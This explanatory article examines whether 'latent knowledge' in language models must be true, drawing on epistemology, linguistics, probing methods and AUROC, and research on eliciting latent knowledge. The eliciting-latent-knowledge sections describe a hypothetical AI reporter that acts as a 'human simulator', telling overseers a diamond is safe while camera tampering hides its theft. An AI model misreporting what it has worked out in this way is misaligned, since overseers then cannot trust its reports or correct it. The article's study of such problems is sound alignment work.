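# Factive and non-factive readings of "latent knowledge" in language models

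## Why knowledge requires truth and belief does not

In AI alignment research, "latent knowledge" means information that a language model holds internally, whether or not its answers show it. On the factive reading, only truths count as latent knowledge, because nobody can know a falsehood. The non-factive reading includes whatever the model internally takes to be true, even if it is mistaken. The choice between them matters mainly when the model is wrong.

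Suppose a language model has stored Sydney as the capital of Australia, although the capital is Canberra. When a user asks for the capital, the model answers "Sydney". A researcher then finds the same association in the model's internal computations and reports, "The model knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia."

Suppose a researcher correctly finds that a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and bases its answer on that representation. The sentence "The model knows that Sydney is the capital" would still be false, because "knows" implies that Sydney is the capital, and the capital is Canberra. A reader who didn't know this would be misled about Australia, even though the researcher's observation of the model was accurate. "The model believes that Sydney is the capital" reports the same observation without implying that Sydney is the capital.

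Researchers can produce such a case on purpose. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) recounts how Meng and colleagues located representations of facts inside a language model in 2022 and edited them, which changed the model's output for the target question and for questions close to it in meaning. The odd way of talking also appears in published research. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts a question to a model in 20 paraphrases, collects 100 answers, and uses statistical tests to find which answers stand out from the rest. It then assigns the model one of five "knowledge statuses" for that question. If a single answer stands out and it is wrong, the status is "consistent wrong knowledge", which is the status the Sydney model would get. Yet elsewhere the paper describes the same status in terms of "strongly held false beliefs", and *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path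 Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) says that on the most common definition, a model knows something if it can answer the corresponding question correctly, which rules out wrong knowledge.

### Factivity and the negation test

Philosophers state the rule as "if S knows that p, then p," where S is the knower and p is a proposition, something true or false, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. So if p is false, S does not know that p, however sure S is. A verb that follows this rule is called factive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives an example from arithmetic: nobody has ever known that eighty-four is a prime number, because it is not one. Most epistemologists accept the rule. But people sometimes say that someone "knew" something they were confident of but wrong about, and the philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued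 from this usage that "know" is not factive.

On the factive reading, a model knows a claim only if the claim is true, whether or not anyone can show that it is. If a coin lands heads and nobody looks, it is still true that it landed heads. So the factive reading does not limit a model's knowledge to what people can check. But where people cannot check a claim, they also cannot tell whether a model's belief in it counts as knowledge.

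Negation shows the difference between "know" and "believe". "She doesn't know that the shop is closed" still suggests that the shop is closed, while "She doesn't believe that the shop is closed" leaves open whether it is. The test and the terms "factive" and "non-factive" come from linguistics. In *Fact* (1970), Kiparsky and Kiparsky sorted English predicates by whether the speaker presupposes that the embedded clause is true, and observed that this presupposition survives negation. A speaker who says either "John regrets that the door is closed" or "John doesn't regret that the door is closed" presupposes that the door is closed. They classed "believe" as non-factive, along with "suppose" and "claim". They classed "know" as factive in meaning, although it lacks some of the grammar of other factives, since English speakers do not say "I know the fact that John is here."

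The test is related to the philosophers' rule but differs from it. The rule is that the positive sentence "she knows that p" entails p. The test concerns what a speaker takes for granted when denying that someone knows that p, or asking whether they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Presupposition* (2011) shows how the two can diverge. "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive" leaves the audience thinking that Luke was alive. But when an American general told reporters in 2008, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", nobody took him to be granting that Omar was alive. If speaker and audience had both accepted that he was, the general would have known it, and his sentence would have been false. The test therefore works best in the third person, which researchers already use when they talk about models.

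Degen and Tonhauser's *Are there factive predicates?* gives evidence of how firm the contrast between knowing and believing is in ordinary speech. Participants imagined overhearing a question at a party, such as "Does Edward think that Julian dances salsa?", and rated on a slider whether the questioner was certain that Julian dances salsa. The experiment covered 20 predicates, and the analysis included 266 people. "Know" was rated near the top of the scale and "think" near the bottom. In between, the ratings rose gradually, with no gap to mark where the factive predicates begin. This is a problem for linguists who want a sharply defined class of factives, but much less of one for the contrast between knowing and believing, because "know" and "think" were far apart.

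When the test is applied to the Sydney model, "The model doesn't know that Canberra is the capital" describes the model well. "The model doesn't know that Sydney is the capital" is literally true by the philosophers' rule but misleading, because it suggests that Sydney is the capital and the model lacks this information. To describe a mistaken model without misleading readers about the world, a researcher needs a non-factive verb in negative sentences as well as positive ones.

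### Belief and credence

To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be the case, and a person can do that and be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes an imaginary robot that stores, in machine language, a sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. When asked which elements make up water, the robot retrieves the sentence and works out a suitable reply. On one leading account, human belief is similar, in that a person believes that p if they have a stored representation of p available for use in inference and in deciding what to do. If the robot's stored formula were false, it would retrieve the formula and reply in the same way, but the reply would be wrong. It is disputed whether a language model's internal states ever play a belief-like role, but the truth of what they represent does not settle the question.

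Belief in this sense is all or nothing. People also have degrees of confidence, which many philosophers call credences and represent on a scale from 0 to 1. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson gives her credence that she will go to the gym later in the day as about 0.8, and her credence that the sun will rise tomorrow as very nearly 1. An older tradition defined credence by betting. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and nothing if it does not. This definition has counterexamples. A monk with no preferences would take no bets, yet could still be confident that the mountain in front of him is Everest. Jackson reports that many philosophers now treat credence simply as confidence.

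Credence is non-factive for the same reason that belief is. Someone can have a credence of 0.9 that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Learning that the capital is Canberra gives them a reason to lower that credence, but it remains true that they had it.

Philosophers disagree about how credence relates to belief. Some hold that believing something is having a credence in it above some threshold, though they disagree about where the threshold lies. Others treat a credence as a belief about what is probable, and a third group thinks that neither reduces to the other. The dispute matters in practice for language models, which routinely compute probabilities. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) measures a model's degree of belief as a probability. But knowledge, as philosophers usually understand it, requires outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to leaning one way.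 If a model assigns 0.6 to Canberra and 0.4 to Sydney as the capital of Australia, it favors the right answer, but it is less clear that it knows the answer.

### What knowledge needs besides truth

The traditional analysis defines knowledge as "justified true belief": S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. *From Evidence to Belief* matches these conditions to work on language models. Tests of whether a response is correct address truth, and work on explanations and on finding evidence addresses justification. The paper itself examines whether a model believes its own responses.

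Justification rules out lucky guesses. Someone who believes for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know it will, even if it does. But justification cannot replace truth, because a person can be justified in believing something false. Gettier (1963) starts from this point in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* Suppose the Sydney model had learned from thousands of otherwise reliable documents that all happened to name the wrong city. It might be as justified as a person relying on the same documents, but on the factive reading its belief still would not count as knowledge.

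Gettier showed that a person can meet all three conditions and still lack knowledge. In his example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, unknown to him, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified and true, but it is true by luck, so it is not knowledge.

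Nearly all epistemologists now accept that a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge, and no other analysis of knowledge has won wide agreement. A correct internal state in a language model may also fail to be knowledge, if the model is right by accident. The factive and non-factive readings differ over whether latent knowledge must be true, but truth is not the only condition that knowledge requires.

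Some philosophers recognise a weaker sense of "know" that does not require justification. In John Hawthorne's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The natural answer is the number who write "Vienna", whatever their reasons. This sense still requires truth, so a student who writes "Salzburg" is not counted. It is probably the sense closest to everyday talk about what a model knows.

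### Outputs, activations, probes and AUROC

The researcher in the opening case looked inside the model. What there is to look at takes some explaining, beginning with the output.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each answer is therefore one draw from a range of possible answers, which is why Xiao and colleagues collect 100. Researchers can also read the probabilities directly. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses a method that asks the model whether a statement is A, correct, or B, incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the sum of the probabilities of A and B. If A has a probability of 0.3 and B has 0.1, the score is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

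Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with 32 layers. At each layer, the model has a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. Researchers often take the list at the final token of a statement, because the model can use everything before that token to compute it. Nobody can identify "Sydney" or "Canberra" just by looking at such a list.

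A probe is a small classifier that does the reading. To build one, researchers collect statements and label each of them 1 for true or 0 for false. They run every statement through the model and save the activations from one layer. Then they fit a set of weights, one for each of the 4,096 numbers, so that the weighted sum comes out high for the statements with label 1 and low for the others. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, the probe's score for a statement is

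$$\sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where h is the list of activations, μ is the average list over the training statements, w is the list of weights, and the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe is linear because, before that last squeeze, it only multiplies and adds. Fitting it changes w and leaves the model as it was. There are simpler recipes. In a study of which attempts at a problem succeed, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) subtracts the average activations of the failed attempts from the average activations of the successful ones, and scores each attempt by how far it lies in the resulting direction.

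To judge a probe, researchers need a measure of how well its scores separate the two groups. A common one is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Here are invented scores for five statements:

| Statement | Label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | 0.9 |
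| Vienna is the capital of Austria | true | 0.7 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | 0.6 |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | 0.4 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false | 0.2 |

Three true statements and two false ones make six true-false pairs. The true statement has the higher score in every pair except Canberra against Sydney, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and ranking every pair in the wrong order gives 0.

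AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.83 if all five scores were half as large, although no statement would then score above 0.5. It also depends on the labels, which in this table come from an atlas. If the scores came from the model that has Sydney stored as the capital, the one pair in the wrong order might accurately reflect what that model represents as true, but it would still lower the AUROC.

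## What researchers have meant by "latent knowledge"

Alignment researchers took the phrase "latent knowledge" mainly from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including things that people cannot check. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Later researchers adopted the name, but they have not all looked for the same thing.

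### The vault and the predictor

Christiano and colleagues imagine a diamond kept in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and people watch the room through a camera. The system is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes in the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate as good.

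Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while someone tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. People approve the plan because the predicted video looks fine. If the model had predicted the theft but not the tampering, it would have predicted a video of an empty pedestal. It predicted a diamond on screen, so Christiano and colleagues write that it "knows" about the tampering (their quotation marks).

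Their inference has a gap, because a predictor that missed both the theft and the tampering would also predict footage of a diamond and be right about the footage by luck. To rule this out, a researcher could have the theft go ahead without the tampering, in which case a predictor that understands the situation should predict an empty pedestal. In the story as told, however, the predictor correctly takes the camera to be compromised, so the factive and non-factive readings agree.

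### Direct translator and human simulator

Christiano and colleagues add a reporter to learn what the predictor has worked out. The reporter is a further part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers can reliably train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and they have to hope that it will still answer well when people are unsure.

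To see how this hope could fail, suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, it can compute probabilities for the others. The people who judge the videos have their own Bayes net, with different variables. The predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space, while a person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

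A reporter could do well in training as either a direct translator or a human simulator. The direct translator converts the predictor's values into the person's terms. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and reports its location. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Both give the same answers on the easy training cases, so the data doesn't favor either one. When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

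In Christiano and colleagues' words, the direct translator fills in what the human "should believe", and the human simulator fills in what the human "would believe". The direct translator has access only to the predictor, so it gives what a person should believe if the predictor is right, although "should" suggests that it has access to the facts. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Such a mapping can be perfect even where the AI's model is wrong.

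### When the predictor is wrong

Christiano and colleagues consider a mistaken predictor only in passing. In one of their proposals, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels what really happened. They note that the operator's trick will sometimes fool the AI as well. In that case the direct translator answers incorrectly, and training penalizes it. They still want the direct translator as their reporter, so they want it to report whatever the predictor has concluded, right or wrong.

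An appendix to the report makes this explicit using the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes from step to step by fixed rules. Observers see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid. The predictor starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that do not fit the observations, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. When asked how probable it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time, the intended reporter adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories in which the object is there. If two histories qualify, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the answer is 0.8. This answer is a credence, so it can accurately report the predictor's state even if the object is not there.

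Christiano and colleagues bring in truth when they define failure. A proposed solution fails if the trained system gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. To demonstrate a failure, one has to argue that the system understood the question, answered it wrongly, and knew the answer was wrong. They admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and must rely on human judgment for now.

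"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" lists features that together would be strong evidence of knowledge. In its vault example, the question might be whether someone tampered with the camera. Tampering changes the footage, so a predictor that tracks tampering gets a better training score. Something in the predictor's computation should vary reliably with tampering, and the predictor should do better because of that link. In the case at hand, where tampering happened, its output should also fit the real world better than a world without tampering. Most of these features concern a reliable connection between the model and the facts, but the last assumes that the answer the model did not report was correct.

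This test counts an answer as a failure only if the answer is false and the system had the correct information. It therefore excludes two kinds of case. In the first, a trick fools the predictor and the direct translator passes on the mistake, so the answer is false, but the system lacked the correct information. In the second, the predictor wrongly represents the diamond as stolen and a human simulator answers that it is safe, which misreports the predictor's state but is true. This scope suits the report's purpose, because the cases that remain are those in which people lose information they could have had.

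What the predictor's variables represent also depends partly on truth. Christiano and colleagues have no precise account of how the direct translator should match the predictor's variables to a person's. Their rough idea is that both sets of variables correspond to the same reality, and that the translator links them through it. A variable in the predictor would then represent the diamond because it generally correlates with the real diamond. This requires the predictor to be right about diamonds much of the time, but not always.

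In one borderline case that Christiano and colleagues describe, the intended answer is arguably not true. The AI explains flu by viruses, but the people questioning it believe in miasma, or bad air. Ten guests at a party fall ill, and someone asks the AI whether miasma was present. The researchers want the AI to answer yes, because such outbreaks have a real cause and "miasma" is these people's word for it. If a poisoner had made the guests ill, the answer should be no. In both cases, the AI is meant to express its own view in the questioner's terms, even when those terms are poor.

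### Three uses of the phrase

The report thus contains three possible meanings of "latent knowledge". The Sydney model from the previous section, which stores the wrong city as Australia's capital, shows how they differ.

| Use | What the phrase refers to | What the Sydney model has |
|---|---|---|
| True content | A correct answer that the model holds internally | Nothing, as far as the capital is concerned |
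| The model's take | Whatever the model takes to be the case | That the capital is Sydney |
| Truth-tracking signal | A pattern in the activations that tends to go with the truth | Perhaps a pattern that favors Canberra |

"Latent knowledge" means true content on the factive reading and the model's take, more plainly called latent belief, on the non-factive reading. A truth-tracking signal is neither of these. Tree rings track past rainfall, and a scientist can use them to tell which years were dry, but nobody would say that the tree has a view about the weather. A ring may also be narrow because insects attacked the tree in a wet year, so the signal can be wrong about that year and still be a good guide overall.

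A language model could contain such a signal without relying on it. Suppose that the activations of the Sydney model reflect how often each city appears in text about parliaments and embassies. A probe trained on the capitals of many countries might pick up this pattern and select Canberra, even though the model answers "Sydney" without using the pattern. The probe would have extracted a correct answer from the activations, but this would not settle whether the model had that answer in any sense resembling knowledge or belief.

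If a model has the right answer and relies on it, all three uses refer to the same thing, and researchers can switch between them without noticing. One sentence on EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* starts with the difficulty of understanding the "beliefs" of models and ends with cases where "our systems know things that we don't". The word "know" suits the worry, since people miss out on a fact only if what the model holds is true. Christiano used a looser test for a talk whose abstract Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*. There, latent "knowledge", again in quotation marks, is what a model builds up about the world because it helps to reduce training error. The example is a video model that infers the positions and speeds of objects to predict the next frame. An estimate of a ball's speed can be slightly off and still help with that, so this kind of usefulness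 does not guarantee truth.

### Searching for beliefs and scoring for truth

ARC's report was theoretical. A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem experimentally in real language models, and used "latent knowledge" in a different sense, to mean what a model takes to be true. The introduction describes a search for a model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge", both words in quotation marks in the original. In a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns writes of recovering "superhuman beliefs".

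Burns and colleagues formally state the problem as correctly answering every question in a set of yes-no questions, using only the model's activations. The questions can be of any kind with a definite answer, such as "Is 22+59=237?" and "Are cats mammals?" They train a probe by contrast-consistent search, which uses no correct answers in training, but they do use correct answers to evaluate it. The probe's score is its accuracy, the share of questions on which it agrees with the dataset's labels.

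An invented example shows the effect of this change. Suppose a model has a definite view on each of 100 yes-no questions and is mistaken on 20. One probe reads the model's view perfectly, so it gets 80 questions right. Another probe follows some pattern that agrees with the truth on 90 questions. The second probe is more accurate, but the first is flawless if the goal is to find the model's beliefs. The second must contradict the model's view on at least 10 questions, because it is wrong on only 10 and the model is wrong on 20. If the model were never mistaken, a probe that read its view perfectly would also get every question right, so no other probe could be more accurate.

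Burns and colleagues compare their probe with one trained on the correct labels, and they treat the labelled probe's accuracy as the ceiling. That ceiling is sensible for extracting right answers, but the ceiling for reading beliefs would be complete agreement with the model's view, however accurate that view was.

Burns and colleagues' method sorts answers into two groups without determining which group means "yes". For the evaluation, they choose whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy on the test questions. If a model is mistaken on 70 out of 100 questions, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would agree with the labels on 30. Swapping "yes" and "no" would raise agreement to 70, so the evaluation would swap them and record the opposite of what the model believes as its knowledge. Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell the groups apart without labels, by testing how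 the model treats two statements joined by "and" or "or", but their reported accuracies do not depend on it.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" remarks that in practice its method "just finds a direction" in the activations that gives high accuracy, and asks in what sense the method is finding truth. It lists as a limitation that the method works only if the model can evaluate whether an input is true and actually does so, and that it is unclear when this holds. High accuracy alone is good evidence that the activations contain a signal that tracks truth, but any conclusion about what the model believes or knows depends on that requirement being met.

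### Alice's knowledge and Bob's

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) describe eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as the search for patterns in a network's activations that "robustly track the true state of the world", even when nobody can trust the network's output. They add that such a method can be useful without being more accurate than people or the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes from theirs. In the same way, a second witness who makes mistakes can still be useful if those mistakes are independent of the first witness's.

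Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 21 + 34 = 65 and reject 55. They tested whether a probe trained on Alice's prompts still picks out the correct answers when the prompt names Bob.

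"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" explains in the caption to its main results that an AUROC score of 1 means a probe is fully aligned with "Alice's (correct) knowledge", and a score of 0 means it is fully aligned with "Bob's knowledge". For two of the four experiments, the score covers only questions where Alice and Bob disagree. Each question has two possible answers and Alice's is correct, so Bob is wrong on all of these questions. On the factive reading, he therefore knows none of the answers, and there is no "Bob's knowledge" for a probe to align with. The word "(correct)" also fits the non-factive reading better, since it would be redundant if all knowledge were correct. The same is true of the paper's phrases "reliable knowledge" and "ground truth knowledge".

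A caption is weak evidence of what anyone means by a word, and Bob is a character the model plays, so "Bob's knowledge" need not describe what the model itself takes to be true. But the caption shows how naturally researchers whose stated aim is the truth use the word non-factively. The score, however, fits the factive reading, because a probe that read Bob's opinions perfectly would get 0, the worst possible result.

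These uses share an assumption, which Mallen and colleagues state openly, that the AI is knowledgeable and only its behavior is untrustworthy. If the model has the right answer, a probe that tracks the truth may well be reading the model's own answer. The assumption is safer for some of their 12 datasets than for others. On the hardest questions in a dataset about authors, a probe trained on the correct labels reached an average AUROC of only 0.64, not far above guessing. The models may not have had those answers, or may have held them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. They may also have had clear but mistaken views that the probe read correctly. A low score does not show which of these explanations is right.

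### Usage in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one use since then. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines ELK as the problem of designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI system "which honestly reports its beliefs". This definition does not need the word "knowledge", which the paper uses in its common-sense meaning. The paper formally represents the system's beliefs as a causal model of the world.

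Their running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Someone asks whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The developers want the system's own best guess, which can be wrong.

Another of their examples shows what the choice of reading would change. Before anyone had identified Neptune through a telescope, astronomers inferred its existence and rough position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. When Johann Galle observed it in 1846, he corrected the calculated position by one degree. On the factive reading, the astronomers knew that there was another planet but did not know its exact position, because their calculation was slightly off. Someone who had asked for their beliefs would have been told that the planet existed and given the slightly wrong position. That answer would still have been useful, because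 a position one degree off shows where to point a telescope.

Friedl and colleagues also say that the knowledge is latent for the person asking the question, a point they say Christiano and colleagues left open. The sunshine is latent because the developers cannot observe it, whether or not the AI can observe it directly. In this sense, a "latent" fact is one hidden from people, and the AI may or may not have been giving true answers about it.

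Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, use both words differently. In their introduction, they describe contrast-consistent search as a way to recover "hidden beliefs". Their formal definition of latent knowledge, however, includes the correct answer. A model has latent knowledge of a fact if two conditions hold. First, at some layer there is a list of weights w for which

$$w \cdot h(\text{correct answer}) > w \cdot h(\text{any other answer}),$$

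where h is the list of activations that the model computes when a given answer follows the question. Second, the model's actual output is not the correct answer. So the knowledge has to be true, as on the factive reading, and it stops being latent as soon as the model gives the right answer. Park and colleagues score their method accordingly, by how often the answer that it elicits matches the ground truth.

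Although the definition specifies the correct answer, it does not ensure that the model has it. The first condition is very easy to meet because it allows a new list of weights for every fact. With four possible answers and activations of 4,096 numbers, the weights must give 1 for the correct answer and 0 for each of the other three. That is four equations with 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution unless the four lists of activations happen to be related in a special way. Under this definition, the Sydney model would almost certainly have latent knowledge that Canberra is the capital, even if nothing in its training had connected Canberra with being a capital. Weights that favor Perth would be just as easy to find, and they would not count as knowledge only because the researcher has labeled Canberra as the correct answer.

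Park and colleagues add a causal check. They push the model's activations in a candidate direction and keep the direction only if the correct answer becomes more probable. But their algorithm takes the correct answer as an input, uses it to select the directions, and then strengthens those directions to obtain the elicited answer. The average accuracy they report, 84.7 percent, is therefore weak evidence that the models held the answers.

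## Uses of "know" that do not require truth

When Mallen and colleagues write about "Bob's knowledge", or Xiao and colleagues about "consistent wrong knowledge", they break the rule that nobody can know a falsehood. This may be a mistake, or they may be using a second sense of "know". Ordinary speech gives some support for such a sense, though philosophers dispute how much. Logicians have a precise account of the state this sense describes, but they call it belief. Computer scientists have talked about false or faulty knowledge for decades.

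### "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers"

Someone rescued from a mountain might say, "I knew I was going to die out there," and few listeners would object, although the speaker is alive. In "The Myth of Factive Verbs" (2010), Allan Hazlett used other sentences of this kind to argue that the everyday word "know" does not require truth. One, adapted from *National Geographic*, is roughly that everyone knew stress caused ulcers until two Australian doctors proved in the early 1980s that bacteria cause them. Another is a line about the captain in the film *Titanic*: "Everything he knows is wrong."

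Such sentences sound acceptable, and Hazlett takes this as evidence that they are true. According to Hannon's *‘Knows’ Entails Truth*, Hazlett holds that a person knows something, in the everyday sense, only if they believe it and have warrant for it, and that a reliably formed belief has warrant even if it is false. Hazlett leaves open whether knowledge requires anything more. A doctor who learned at a good medical school in 1970 that stress causes ulcers would meet at least these two conditions.

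Hazlett then has to explain why listeners normally infer from "she knows that the shop is closed" that the shop is closed. He thinks the speaker suggests this, although the sentence does not entail it. If a local tells a driver that there is a gas station around the corner, the driver assumes it is open, but the sentence would still be true if the station were shut for repairs. Similarly, suppose one police officer asks another what the FBI has found out about a bomb and is told, "They know the bomb was homemade." The first officer assumes it was, because the answer would otherwise be unhelpful.

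Hazlett's theory is about the word "know" in ordinary talk. It allows philosophers to hold that knowledge, in the sense they study, requires truth, but he denies that they can support this view by pointing to how people speak.

Turri (2011), in *Mythology of the Factive*, replies that many of the examples involve no false knowledge. In one of his own examples, a thief begging an emperor for mercy knows he is going to die, and then the emperor pardons him. It was true that the thief was going to die, because the emperor fully intended to have him killed before changing his mind. The climber's sentence allows the same reading. In *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge*, a later defense of his argument, Hazlett calls this point worth conceding but not obviously right. He cites Dakota Meyer, an American Marine who reportedly said of a narrow escape in Afghanistan, "I didn't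 think I was going to die. I knew I was."

The ulcer sentence is harder to explain in this way, since nothing about ulcers changed in the 1980s. Turri suggests it could mean that some people knew stress caused some ulcers before the doctors proved that bacteria cause some. This reading is strained because the speaker is clearly saying that the old view was mistaken. Turri also suggests, more plausibly, that the sentence already exaggerates with "everyone" and that "knew" may be part of the exaggeration. The Sydney model from the earlier sections is like the ulcer case, because Sydney was never about to become the capital of Australia.

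Turri also argues that if "know" only suggested truth, a speaker should be able to take the suggestion back. "I drove home in rush hour traffic, though happily it was very light" sounds fine, but "They know the bomb was homemade, although it wasn't" sounds terrible. Hazlett answers that some suggestions are hard to take back. If a passenger standing on a crowded train says to someone sprawled across two seats, "I'm curious whether it would be physically possible for you to make room," adding "not that you should" does not remove the hint that the person should move. Hazlett requires only that "know" can appear without the suggestion in some other conversation, such as a lecture in 1995 on how views about ulcers had changed. He thinks the bomb sentence sounds bad because the officer wanted to learn about the bomb, and a report on the FBI's state of mind is irrelevant to that.

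Another version of Turri's bomb story resembles the situation of researchers who study a mistaken model. The two speakers are terrorist moles who built the bomb in a sophisticated facility and arranged the evidence so that the FBI reliably, but wrongly, concludes that it was homemade. One mole asks what the FBI has learned, and the other says, "They know the bomb was homemade." Both moles know that it was not, so the answer cannot mislead either of them about the bomb, and they want to hear about the FBI's state of mind. The answer still seems false to Turri.

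Two researchers discussing the Sydney model are in the same position as the moles, since both researchers know that Canberra is the capital and are interested only in what the model has stored. If Turri has judged the moles' conversation correctly, "It knows that Sydney is the capital" is also false when one researcher says it to the other, and irrelevance cannot explain why it sounds wrong. Readers who hear nothing wrong with the moles' answer will find this argument less convincing.

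### Taking the protagonist's point of view

Hazlett's critics still need to explain why the ulcer sentence sounds acceptable if it is false. Many of them use an idea that Richard Holton proposed in 1997 and called protagonist projection. A storyteller might say that a man gave a woman a ring studded with diamonds, but the diamonds turned out to be glass. Listeners understand that the stones were never diamonds. The storyteller uses the word because someone in the story would have used it. Dahlman (2017), in *The protagonist projection hypothesis*, describes this as speakers projecting themselves into someone else's mind. On this account, "everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" is not literally true but describes how things seemed to people at the time.

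Buckwalter (2014), in *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*, tested the idea in five experiments that asked people to paraphrase such sentences. In one task, participants read the ulcer sentence and chose whether "everyone knew" meant "everyone thought they knew" or "everyone really did know". Hazlett, discussing an early version of the work, reports that the great majority chose "thought they knew". Buckwalter concludes that the non-factive uses are not literal and that protagonist projection explains them better.

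Hazlett objects that participants may have taken the question to be about ulcers. Answering "everyone really did know" seems to imply that stress causes ulcers, so participants who want to avoid this will choose the other answer, whatever "know" means. This worry is reasonable when there are only two options. But it also applies to Buckwalter's sentence about pupils who "learned" in school that the First World War was fought to make the world safe for democracy, when it was really fought for the Western powers. Hazlett reports that participants split about evenly on that sentence between "thought they learned" and "really did learn". The worry therefore does not explain why participants accepted false learning much more readily than false knowledge, and Hazlett acknowledges that this difference still needs an explanation.

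Hannon offers a conversational test. Someone says, "The ancients knew the earth was flat," and a listener asks, "So, did they really know the shape of the earth?" The natural answer is no. But the listener has changed the question, because knowing the shape of something means having the right answer about it, and the original sentence was about a particular wrong answer. Hazlett points out that even "Did they really know that the earth was flat?" can be a question about whether the ancients' culture treated flatness as settled fact or as a guess. On that reading, the answer might be yes.

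Hannon has better evidence in what people say when they find out they were wrong. Suppose a man walks past a gorge every morning, and whenever he has seen water flowing, it has still been flowing that evening. One morning he sees plenty of water and says he knows the gorge won't be dry that evening, but it is. He would then say he only thought he knew, even though he had formed his belief by a reliable method. Hazlett wants a theory on which most of what people ordinarily say is true, but if reliable belief were enough for knowledge, this man's correction and a great many others like it would be false.

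Protagonist projection also explains some sentences about models. Someone might say, "The assistant knew that Parliament was in Sydney, so it booked a flight there." This tells a short story from the assistant's side, and the speaker would probably back down if asked whether the assistant really knew that. (Whether a model has a point of view for the speaker to adopt depends on what its internal states are like.)

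The explanation works less well for research findings. When Xiao and colleagues give a model the status "consistent wrong knowledge", they mean that it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer instead of guessing. If asked whether the model really had this wrong knowledge, they could sensibly say yes, because the statement is literally true in the technical sense they have defined. A researcher who writes "the model knows that Sydney is the capital" without defining "knows" can't defend the sentence in this way. If that sentence is a case of projection, it is a poor way to report a result because it is literally false.

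Hazlett also suspects that the genuine non-factive uses mostly concern what a community treats as obvious, as when a sociologist describes the knowledge of a culture. This may be part of why people who work on language models readily use "knowledge" this way. A model trained only on text from before 1980 would have absorbed the claim that stress causes ulcers, and in the sociologist's sense that claim would be part of the model's knowledge.

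### Replacing truth with consistency

Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p". They state the requirement of truth as an axiom, often called the truth axiom:

$$Kp \rightarrow p.$$

For belief, they write Bp and drop this axiom, since a belief can be false. The usual logic of belief has a weaker axiom in its place, which requires only consistency:

$$Bp \rightarrow \neg B\neg p.$$

In words, an agent that believes p does not also believe that p is false.

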